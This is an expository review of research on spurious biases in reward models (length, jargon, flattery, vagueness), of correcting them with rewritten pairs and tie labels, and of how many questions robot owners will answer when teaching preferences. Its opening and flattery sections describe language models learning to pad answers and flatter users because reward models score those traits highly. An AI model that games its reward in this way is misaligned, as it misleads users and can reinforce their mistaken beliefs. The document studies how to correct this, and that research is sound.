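A language model can lengthen an answer or add a compliment, so researchers can make thousands of pairs of texts that differ in one attribute. They mostly use these pairs to test reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, so if the reward model gives points for length, the language model will learn to pad its answers.

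### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs for five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o answer a question, then lengthen the answer, then shorten the longer version, each time telling it to change nothing else. The pair consists of the two rewritten texts, so both contain the traces that any rewrite by a language model leaves, such as smoother phrasing. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those traces with the effect of length.

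The pairs still differ in more than the intended attribute. In a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the short version mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The long version also recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a reader who prefers it may like the extra detail rather than the length. Under the instructions for vagueness, the versions differ in both breadth and depth by design, because the vague one touches on many topics and the specific one goes deeper into a single topic.

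### Using the pairs as a test

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often a reward model gave the higher score to the text with more of the attribute. To learn how often it should, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs per attribute, with the option to say that the two texts were equally good. Paid online participants judged four of the attributes, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about language research.

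The four reward models scored the longer text higher in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of human judges preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more flattering text about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The result for list formatting was different. The researchers had listed it as a bias, and the reward models favoured the more structured text in 89.5% of pairs, but people favoured it about as often. Without the human judgements, it would have looked like the worst of the five biases.

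People also disagreed with each other. Going by the published agreement rate for length, all three judges chose the same text in only about one in six of the pairs that had a majority, so the majority's choice is a poor guide to what any one reader wants.

### Using them as training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took pairs of answers from the original training data in which neither answer had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. The answers in these pairs differ in more than the added attribute, because they already differed in whatever made one better. The researchers assumed that adding jargon or padding would not have made the losing answer better than the winner, and they report no human check of that.

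Retraining on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute was enough to change the models. Disagreement with the human majority fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For length it fell by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. A model retrained on length, jargon and vagueness together scored the longer text higher in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still well above the human figure.

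For lists and flattery, disagreement rose by about four or five points, also within the range of chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. It may happen because the added attribute is always in the losing text, so a model can fit the new examples by penalizing lists when it should only have stopped rewarding them.

### Labelling a pair as a tie

A tie states more directly that an attribute should count neither for nor against an answer. It is a pair of texts that differ only in something irrelevant, with a label that says they are equally good. Under the noisy-choice formula, the loss for a tie averages the losses for both possible answers:

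tie loss = −½ × [log P(A over B) + log P(B over A)]

If the model scores the two texts equally, each probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, its minimum. If the scores differ by 2, the loss is 1.13. Training on ties therefore closes the gap between the two scores, whichever text scored higher.

Bıyık and colleagues let a person answer "About Equal" when two drives seemed alike to her. In most work with ties, a program edits the text and attaches the tie label without asking anyone.

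### Which ties help

*Selective Tie Learning* examines which ties are worth training on in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The model's implicit score for an answer is proportional to how much training has raised that answer's log probability.

A model can learn to rely on a spurious feature for two reasons. Winning answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with a quality that people do care about. Both problems come from how the data were collected, so collecting more data the same way doesn't help. A tied pair avoids both, because its two texts are equal in everything that matters and each is equally likely to be marked as the winner.

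A tie pushes the model's scores for the two texts together, and the push is stronger when the gap between them is larger. Its strength is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap. This is 0 when the scores are already equal, 0.24 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.96 for a gap of 4, and it levels off at 1.

Ties also differ in how they change the model's weights, and some make the model rely more on spurious features. Suppose a model wrongly gives 2 points per unit of length and takes off 1 point per unit of emojis, and a tie compares a plain answer with one that has an extra unit of each. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, and training can close it by lowering either weight. If the original preference data constrain the length weight tightly and the emoji weight loosely, the weights might move to 1.9 and −1.4. The gap has halved, but the model relies more on spurious features. The analysis measures this reliance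 as the average squared contribution of spurious features to the score gap in ordinary pairs. If the two features vary equally and independently, that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which has risen from 5 to 5.57.

One selection rule predicts this effect for every candidate tie and keeps those with the largest predicted reductions. For small amounts of tie training, the researchers prove that no other set of the same size does better. In a simple simulated model where they could calculate everything exactly, the predictions had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, including all those predicted to do harm. But the calculation depends on how tightly the existing data constrain each weight, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in a language model.

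The rule that takes less compute keeps the ties with the largest score gap in either direction, which only requires running the model on both texts. If the differences within ties follow a bell curve with the same shape as the differences in ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the size of the gap. A tie with a gap of 4 therefore has about eight times the expected benefit of a tie with a gap of 1.

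### Hotels and emojis

The researchers tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a little random noise determined which was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, usually favoured the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. To make a tie, a program took the better hotel's description and replaced those seven details with another hotel's.

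In the other task, the model chose between a safe and an unsafe answer, and the safe one usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The program made ties by deleting the emojis from the safe answer. Each task had 2,000 candidate ties, and the results on the reversed tests were:

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
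| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

With no ties, the hotel model was right 30.5% of the time. The less demanding rule did about as well as the more demanding one on hotels and better on emojis. The selected ties also beat random ones when the spurious details were unrelated to quality, so the model had not just learned to prefer old buildings. Where the old pattern still held, using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on emojis and did not lower it on hotels. These results are averages over three training runs. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same advantage, though its hotel accuracy was lower.

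Those models were trained from the beginning with the ties included. When the researchers instead continued training a finished hotel model on all the ties, its accuracy with unrelated details rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but its reaction to swapped details also grew, from 27.4 to 32.8 on their measure. Training from the beginning reduced that reaction to 0.5. A developer who patches a finished model and checks only its accuracy could therefore think the shortcut was gone.

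Selecting ties by score gap carries a risk that these tasks could not reveal. A large gap may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, or that the edit made the answer worse and the model correctly scored it lower. The rule would select both kinds of tie first. In the hotel task, a formula guaranteed that the edits left quality unchanged, and the researchers reported no human check of the emoji ties. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties from ordinary preference data. If a designer can show people only a few ties, those ties should be the ones with the largest gaps.

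### Editing what matters instead

A designer can make ties this way only for attributes they already suspect are spurious. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method meant to work without a list of spurious attributes. Crome has a language model name the qualities that a good answer to a given question needs, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the better version becomes the preferred answer in the pair.

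Crome creates tied pairs by changing the question. For example, it might place two answers about exercise, one long and neatly formatted and the other short and plain, under a question about filing taxes. Neither answers that question, so the pair is labeled a tie. Training on such ties teaches the reward model not to score answers higher for length or formatting alone, without anyone having to name those attributes.

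A reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized language model, and trained with Crome ranked 87.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also pairs answers with unrelated questions. On a second benchmark, which alters the answers with paraphrases, irrelevant text or stray punctuation, Crome scored 72.7%, ordinary training 60.0% and RRM 64.7%. Crome beat both on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, though it had not trained on any of them. On held-out data from the original source, it was about one percentage point worse than RRM.

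The researchers also tried paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions a tie, but the paraphrase could accidentally change the answer's quality. Keeping both answers unchanged and replacing the question avoids that problem. However, the theory behind *Selective Tie Learning* doesn't cover such pairs, because two answers to the wrong question can still differ in content that affects the model's judgment.

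Crome labels each pair according to how it was made. The main text mentions a verification step but no human judges. A filter then keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model was uncertain or wrong. This carries the same risk as selecting by score gap, because a good reward model also appears wrong when a pair is mislabelled.

### Who decides that an attribute is irrelevant

When a robot asks whether the mug's material should matter, its owner decides. With texts, the designers or another language model usually decide in advance which attributes matter, and the pairs apply that judgement to every user. The hotel task treats the floor number, the building's age and the year of its last renovation as irrelevant, which is correct in the experiment because a formula defines the better hotel. But the floor number would matter to a traveller who can't manage stairs.

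Designers sometimes have good reasons not to leave the decision to users. Bharadwaj and colleagues object to flattery because it can reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs, and a user who enjoys being agreed with is a poor judge of whether that is happening. But their measure still treats the human majority as correct about flattery. The reward models already favoured flattering texts less often than people did, and when retraining made them favour such texts even less, their score got worse, though designers who think flattery is harmful might call the change an improvement. Human judgements show what people like, but designers still have to decide whether the model should reward it.

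### What a single edit leaves out

The main objection to edited pairs, which comes from earlier work on text classifiers, is that a model trained on them can learn to use the edited feature and ignore others that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied examples that people had minimally edited so that the correct answer changed. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Given a picture caption about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, "the two children are eating something" follows. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A model trained on this pair can learn that only the verb matters, and then miss the error when "two" becomes "three".

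In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that a relevant feature nobody edits looks just like a spurious one. If the edits change too small a share of the relevant features, training on them gives worse results than not using them. Their 2021 experiments supported this. A classifier trained on edits that inserted words was right 79.3% of the time on new insertions but only 55.0% on edits involving negation, while one trained on the same number of ordinary examples reached 69.3% on the negation edits. They also found that the edits people wrote strengthened two existing shortcuts, reliance on shared words and reliance on negation. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already reported that training on edited pairs had no advantage over training on a similar amount of ordinary data, though it recommended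 edited pairs for testing.

Joshi and He got better accuracy on unfamiliar data when they mixed more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that, on most sentiment tests from outside the training domain, looser edits written by a machine worked better as training data than edits written by people. Bharadwaj and colleagues, including Joshi, replied in 2025 that low variety is a problem for generic edits, while theirs target specific biases. This is a fair defence of correcting a known fault, but targeted edits don't help with a bias that nobody has listed.

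The objection applies differently to ties. Joshi and He's edits change something relevant, so they can teach a model to neglect other relevant features. An exact tie changes only something irrelevant, so it doesn't directly affect how the model weighs the features that matter. But it also leaves other spurious features uncorrected, so deleting emojis from a thousand answers doesn't teach a model to stop rewarding length. The original objection applies to Crome if its language model fails to name a quality that matters, although Crome's results on unfamiliar disguises suggest that its mixture of pairs is varied enough to help.

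Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, criticise earlier fixes for treating one shortcut at a time. Without editing any texts, their training loss penalises any correlation between the score and several shortcuts at once, such as length and tone, but a designer still has to list the shortcuts. A test limited to the edited attribute would also miss a shift to another feature, like the one Lamparth and colleagues saw when they penalised length. *Selective Tie Learning* measures a language model's reliance only on the details that the program swaps or deletes.

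## How many questions people will answer

A program can label pairs of edited texts indefinitely, but a household robot can ask only its owner. In the broken vase example, a robot that has eight candidate faults and asks every question five times needs up to 35 answers if it changes one fault at a time, and 15 if each question halves the remaining candidates. Whether the owner will answer that many depends on her query budget, the number of questions she can be asked before she stops or her answers get worse. Most studies can't show this limit because the researchers fixed the number of questions in advance and participants answered them all. A few let people refuse questions or decide when to stop.

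### A robot that asks all the time

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. The teacher laid two paper shapes together and told Simon whether they made, for example, a house, which meant a pink triangle on top of any square. Simon could ask the teacher to replace one shape and say whether the result still counted. This question is close to a one-feature contrast, although the new shape could differ in colour, shape and size at once.

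Each of the 24 people taught Simon in four sessions. Simon asked no questions in one session, and in another it asked after every example. In a third, it asked only when it had learned nothing from the last example or when few useful examples remained. In the other session, it asked only when the teacher invited a question. Without questions, six people taught their concept exactly, and all three versions that asked questions did significantly better. People also preferred those versions. However, the silent version always came first, and each version was paired with a different concept, so some of the ratings probably reflect how intuitive people found the concept.

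People rated the robot that asked every time the easiest to teach, and one said it took no thinking, but others complained of being bombarded or of having only a minor role. When asked to choose between the robot that asked sometimes and the one that waited for an invitation, two thirds chose the one that waited. The rest liked having less to do.

The teachers could ignore any question, but they answered a larger share of the constant questioner's questions than of the others', the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. One reason is that Simon could change only one piece at a time, so it sometimes asked about an arrangement it already understood so that it could get to a useful one. These intermediate questions were more common when Simon asked rarely, and the teachers often noticed and declined them. Among the useful questions alone, people refused the constant questioner more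 often. People therefore seem to lose patience both when questions are frequent and when they are pointless.

Cakmak and colleagues told people to keep teaching the robot Simon until they were satisfied that it had learned the concept or thought it had stopped making progress. People often misjudged what Simon knew, overestimating it after sessions without questions and underestimating it after sessions with questions. When Simon asked questions, they kept teaching after it had nothing left to learn, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time.

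### The easiest question to answer

People decline questions they think are bad, so *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds: feature queries, requests for a demonstration, and label queries, in which the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. According to Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, 72% of people found feature queries the smartest. People found label queries the easiest to answer.

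Cakmak and Thomaz point out that the easiest question has the same weakness as any plain disapproval, because a "no" counts against the whole movement even though only part of it may have gone wrong.

In a separate experiment on what people ask when they are learning, twelve people watched videos of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like a sandwich, and asked the experimenter questions before trying the tasks themselves. Of their questions, 82% were about features, 14% asked for a judgement on an action, and 4% asked for a demonstration. Some asked whether a single step was right, which avoids blaming the whole movement for one mistake. The feature questions mostly asked whether a feature mattered, had to have a certain value, or could have another one. Most were yes-or-no questions, and people often held up an object or acted out the movement while asking.

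The participants asked about 41 questions each in roughly 25 minutes. That shows how much a curious learner wants to know, but a teacher may not be happy to answer as many. The study also suggests a way for a robot to ask "Does the way I hold it matter?" without relying on words alone.

### When people choose to stop

A question can also seem pointless because the person misreads it. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To get a clear answer about height, it shows one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The owner reasonably concludes that it still hasn't learned where the dishes go.

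Their remedy scores each possible question on two counts:

score = information the robot expects to gain + λ × probability the person would give to what the robot has really learned

The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to the robot being understood. To estimate the second term, the method assumes that people remember the last few questions and expect a robot to keep constant whatever it is sure of and vary whatever it is unsure of. In the dishes example, the robot would then show two movements that both stack the dishes, one carrying them higher than the other.

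Habibian and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a real robot arm. Ten people taught it to stack dishes, answering up to twelve questions and stopping whenever they chose. The robot had usually learned their preferences after two to four questions. When it chose questions only for the information they would give it, people were never confident that it had learned, and they answered all twelve. When it used the combined score, they stopped after about six.

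Neither number measures how many questions people will tolerate. Those who answered twelve had reached the limit and might have answered more, and those who answered six stopped because they thought the robot was ready. The study had only ten participants, who had come to a laboratory to teach a robot. Still, it shows that people who are free to stop will answer at least a dozen questions when they believe the robot needs them, and that half of those questions may be wasted if the robot doesn't show its progress.

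Ten other people each answered 48 questions, a fixed eight for each combination of three tasks and two kinds of robot. They found the combined score's questions significantly easier to answer and better focused, but rated the robot's learned behaviour about the same.

If a robot asks five questions about a vase, an owner who has just said she doesn't mind a whole vase and then gets the same picture again will think the robot didn't listen. The removal test has a milder version of this problem. It shows her an unbroken vase on a wet floor, and if she has already complained about wet floors, she may think the robot has forgotten. The robot can avoid this by fixing whatever it already knows to be wrong in the picture before it asks about the rest.

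Contrasts that vary one feature can also be easier to answer. Some of the participants didn't know how to answer when one option got the height right and the stacking wrong and the other did the reverse. Habibian and colleagues now suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when its questions are meant to gather information, though it may vary several when they are only meant to show what it has learned. In an online survey of 50 people, questions that varied two preferences at once showed what the robot had learned as clearly as questions that varied one. The survey didn't test how well people could answer the questions, and the task involved only three preferences.

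### A rule for the robot

People answer questions for too long when they can't tell what the robot knows, but the robot can use what it knows to decide when to stop. In their 2019 paper on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, which could represent the time it takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The robot subtracts this cost from the information it expects to gain, and stops when the result is below zero for every question.

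They prove that stopping is then the best choice, because answers overlap. On average, the robot learns no more from a question after hearing other answers than it would by asking it now. So if no single question is worth the burden on the owner now, no series of questions is worth the total burden. The proof treats the burden of each question as fixed. The conclusion still holds if the owner is getting tired and each question is more of a burden than the last. But if she is busy now and will be free this evening, questions will become less of a burden, and the robot should wait instead of giving up.

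The vase shows how the rule works. There were four candidate features, and the owner answered correctly 90% of the time. Suppose that the robot asks one-feature questions about breakage and that each answer points to breakage:

| Answers so far | Probability that breakage is the target | Expected gain from the next question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.41 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 0.41 bits |
| 2 | 96% | 0.08 bits |
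| 3 | 99.6% | 0.01 bits |

With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the robot asks two questions and stops. At 0.05 bits it asks three, and at 0.5 bits it asks none and never finds out what upset the owner. The penalty represents the owner's irritation at being questioned, and nobody knows how many bits that irritation should count for.

Bıyık and colleagues didn't measure how many questions people will answer. They used 100 simulated users to set the constant in their cost formula so that the robot would stop asking at about the point where its estimate of their preferences levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 other simulated users. The rule was therefore useful for stopping when the robot had little left to learn, but it couldn't account for a person who wanted to stop sooner. In their study with real people, everyone answered 30 questions comparing behaviours, and after each one rated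 how easy the choice had been and said whether they could see a difference.

### Pairs too alike to judge

Answers can get worse long before a person gives up, partly from fatigue and partly because the questions can get harder as the robot learns. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. A rule that halves the range would ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, and she couldn't see the difference. Habibian and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations, where information-seeking robots asked harder questions over time and the simulated people answered "I don't know" more often. A study that found worse answers at question 30 than at question 5 would have to separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of harder questions.

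*Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) argues that questions chosen only for the robot's benefit can slow people down or cause them to make more mistakes, and proposes that the robot also consider how each question follows from the last. A robot that asks about the vase, then the lamp, then the rug makes its owner picture the room again for each question.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots doing tasks such as turning a dial or walking, and asked which did better. They varied how much the two clips differed in true reward. As the difference shrank, people could answer for fewer pairs, and more of the answers they gave were wrong.

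Their method learns from those skipped pairs. It places every clip at a point in an abstract space, pulls together the clips that people couldn't tell apart, pushes apart those they could, and then favours pairs at distances where people have usually managed to answer. On the walking task, with 100 questions in each of three runs, it did better than OPRL, a method that picks the pairs its reward models disagree about most:

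| Method | Pairs people could answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 63% | 87% |
| OPRL | 53% | 67% |

Out of 100 questions, CLARIFY would get about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and OPRL about 36 correct and 18 wrong. The researchers answered the questions themselves and knew the tasks well, so an ordinary owner might do worse with either method. Choosing only the clearest pairs was less effective than CLARIFY's rule in tests with simulated answers. The robot succeeded on 61% of attempts to turn the dial when trained on the clearest pairs and 78% with CLARIFY's, probably because the clearest pairs resembled one another and so gave the robot repeated information.

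One-feature contrasts can be hard to answer because the two scenes are otherwise identical. A broken vase is easy to tell from a whole one, but a cup 30 cm from a laptop looks much like a cup 35 cm away. The robot can compare 10 cm with 60 cm instead, but it then learns less about how close to the laptop the owner will allow a cup.

Mu and colleagues leave skipped pairs out of the data that train the reward. But when two options differ in only one feature, "I can't choose" may be exactly the answer the robot needs. An owner who doesn't care about colour should say it about a red vase and a blue one, but she would also say it if she hadn't noticed that the colour changed. Bıyık and colleagues' extra question about whether the person could see a difference would separate these two cases, but it requires a second answer.

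### Why paid respondents may put up with more

Survey researchers have more experience than roboticists with long runs of questions. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles, such as two political candidates or two flats to rent, with features that vary independently and at random. In the vase example, each scene would have a random colour, position and floor, and the vase would be broken in half of the scenes. Red and broken would no longer go together, so the learner could compare how often a person objects to broken and whole vases across all the colours. The scenes in a pair could differ in more than one feature, because the other differences average out.

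Random errors in people's answers average out only over many responses, so survey researchers pool hundreds or thousands of people, which a robot with one owner can't do.

In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018) tested how many such choices people can make before they start answering carelessly. Members of paid online panels made up to 30 choices, and the quality of their answers fell by a detectable but small amount. The researchers concluded that similar surveys can include dozens of questions. This is the best evidence that fatigue alone does little harm across 30 questions. However, at least a tenth of respondents to the Dutch survey about states of health gave up, so studying only the completed answers leaves out less patient people.

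A robot's owner will probably be less patient than these panel members, who have set aside the time and get paid for finishing. The robot's questions interrupt whatever she is doing, come just after it has broken something of hers, and may come again next week. She can also switch the robot off, losing only its help.

But an owner has a reason to answer that a panel member lacks, since she has to live with the result. The people who taught Habibian's robot all twelve times seem to have continued because they wanted it to get the dishes right. Which of these matters more is unknown, because nobody has counted how many questions owners will answer from a robot in their own homes when they are free to stop.

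### Putting up with the damage instead

An owner may also prefer to put up with a side effect rather than answer questions about it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, surveyed people online about side effects that are annoying but not dangerous, and analysed 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. For the household robot, 77% said they would tolerate side effects such as water sprayed on the wall while it cleaned the floor. Their average tolerance rating was 3.06 on a scale of 1 to 5.

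For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs, so tolerance depends on how bad the effect is. Tolerance may also decline over time. About half of respondents in each survey said side effects wouldn't change their trust in the system, but 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problem continued.

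Many respondents preferred to change the house. About 74% were willing to lay down a protective sheet, and 64% of those (nearly half of all respondents) would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer didn't supply one. A sheet solves the problem without the robot having to learn what the owner dislikes. In the same researchers' simulations, the person who rearranged the room needed to see at most five of the robot's runs, while the robots that learned from approval were each allowed up to 500 pieces of feedback.

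The survey asked people what they would do about side effects they had only read about, and it didn't ask how many questions they would answer. An owner whose wall is wet may be less forgiving. Even so, an owner would probably rather put up with some water on the wall than answer fifteen questions from a robot about it. For mild damage, the stopping rule should set a high penalty for each question relative to the harm it could prevent.

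### Fifteen questions or thirty-five

The table sets out what people did in the studies, including several from earlier sections. Figures for time are rare.

| Study | What each person did | Time | Who decided when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and colleagues, 2010 | Taught a robot four concepts | Until satisfied | The participant |
| Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012 | Asked about 41 questions | About 25 minutes | The participant, after at least three per task |
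| Basu and colleagues, 2018 | Answered 40 questions about driving, half of them in two parts | – | The researchers |
| Jonker and colleagues, 2018 | Made 21 choices about health | – | The researchers, but 10 to 14% gave up |
| Bansak and colleagues, 2018 | Made up to 30 choices between profiles | – | The researchers |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | Answered 30 questions about a robot's behaviour | – | The researchers |
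| Habibian and colleagues, 2021, fixed number | Answered 48 questions in six sets | – | The researchers |
| Habibian and colleagues, 2021, free to stop | Answered about 6 questions for one robot and 12 for the other | – | The participant, up to 12 per robot |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Answered 30 questions about mushrooms | – | The researchers |
| Morris and colleagues, 2025 | Made 100 choices between homes or films | – | The researchers |
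| Merker and colleagues, 2026 | Gave 18 demonstrations | About 5 minutes of guiding the arm | The researchers |

Thirty-five questions is within the range that people have answered when researchers set the number. At the pace of the 2012 experiment, about 37 seconds per question including time spent watching videos and trying out the tasks, thirty-five would take about 22 minutes and fifteen about nine. But fifteen is more than the twelve that Habibian's participants could answer for one robot, and they stopped after six when they could see its progress. Those thirty-five or fifteen questions would also cover only one accident. A robot that caused one new kind of damage a month and asked fifteen questions each time would ask 180 in a year.

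Instead of asking every question five times, the robot can move on as soon as one reply leads the other by two. This cuts the fifteen answers to about nine, still assuming that each answer is right 80% of the time. The four-question plan from the vase example does better. It asks three halving questions and then uses a removal test to check the conclusion, without repeating any question. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all three halving answers are correct 73% of the time. If the removal test agrees with the conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is right rises to 96%. The robot needs more questions only when the test disagrees, which happens about one time in three.

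Four questions is well within the six that people chose to answer, but the plan depends heavily on how clear the pictures are. Mu and colleagues measured 87% accuracy for CLARIFY's pairs, and at that accuracy four agreeing answers give a 93% chance that the robot has found the fault. At the 67% they measured for the other method's pairs, the chance is only 46%.
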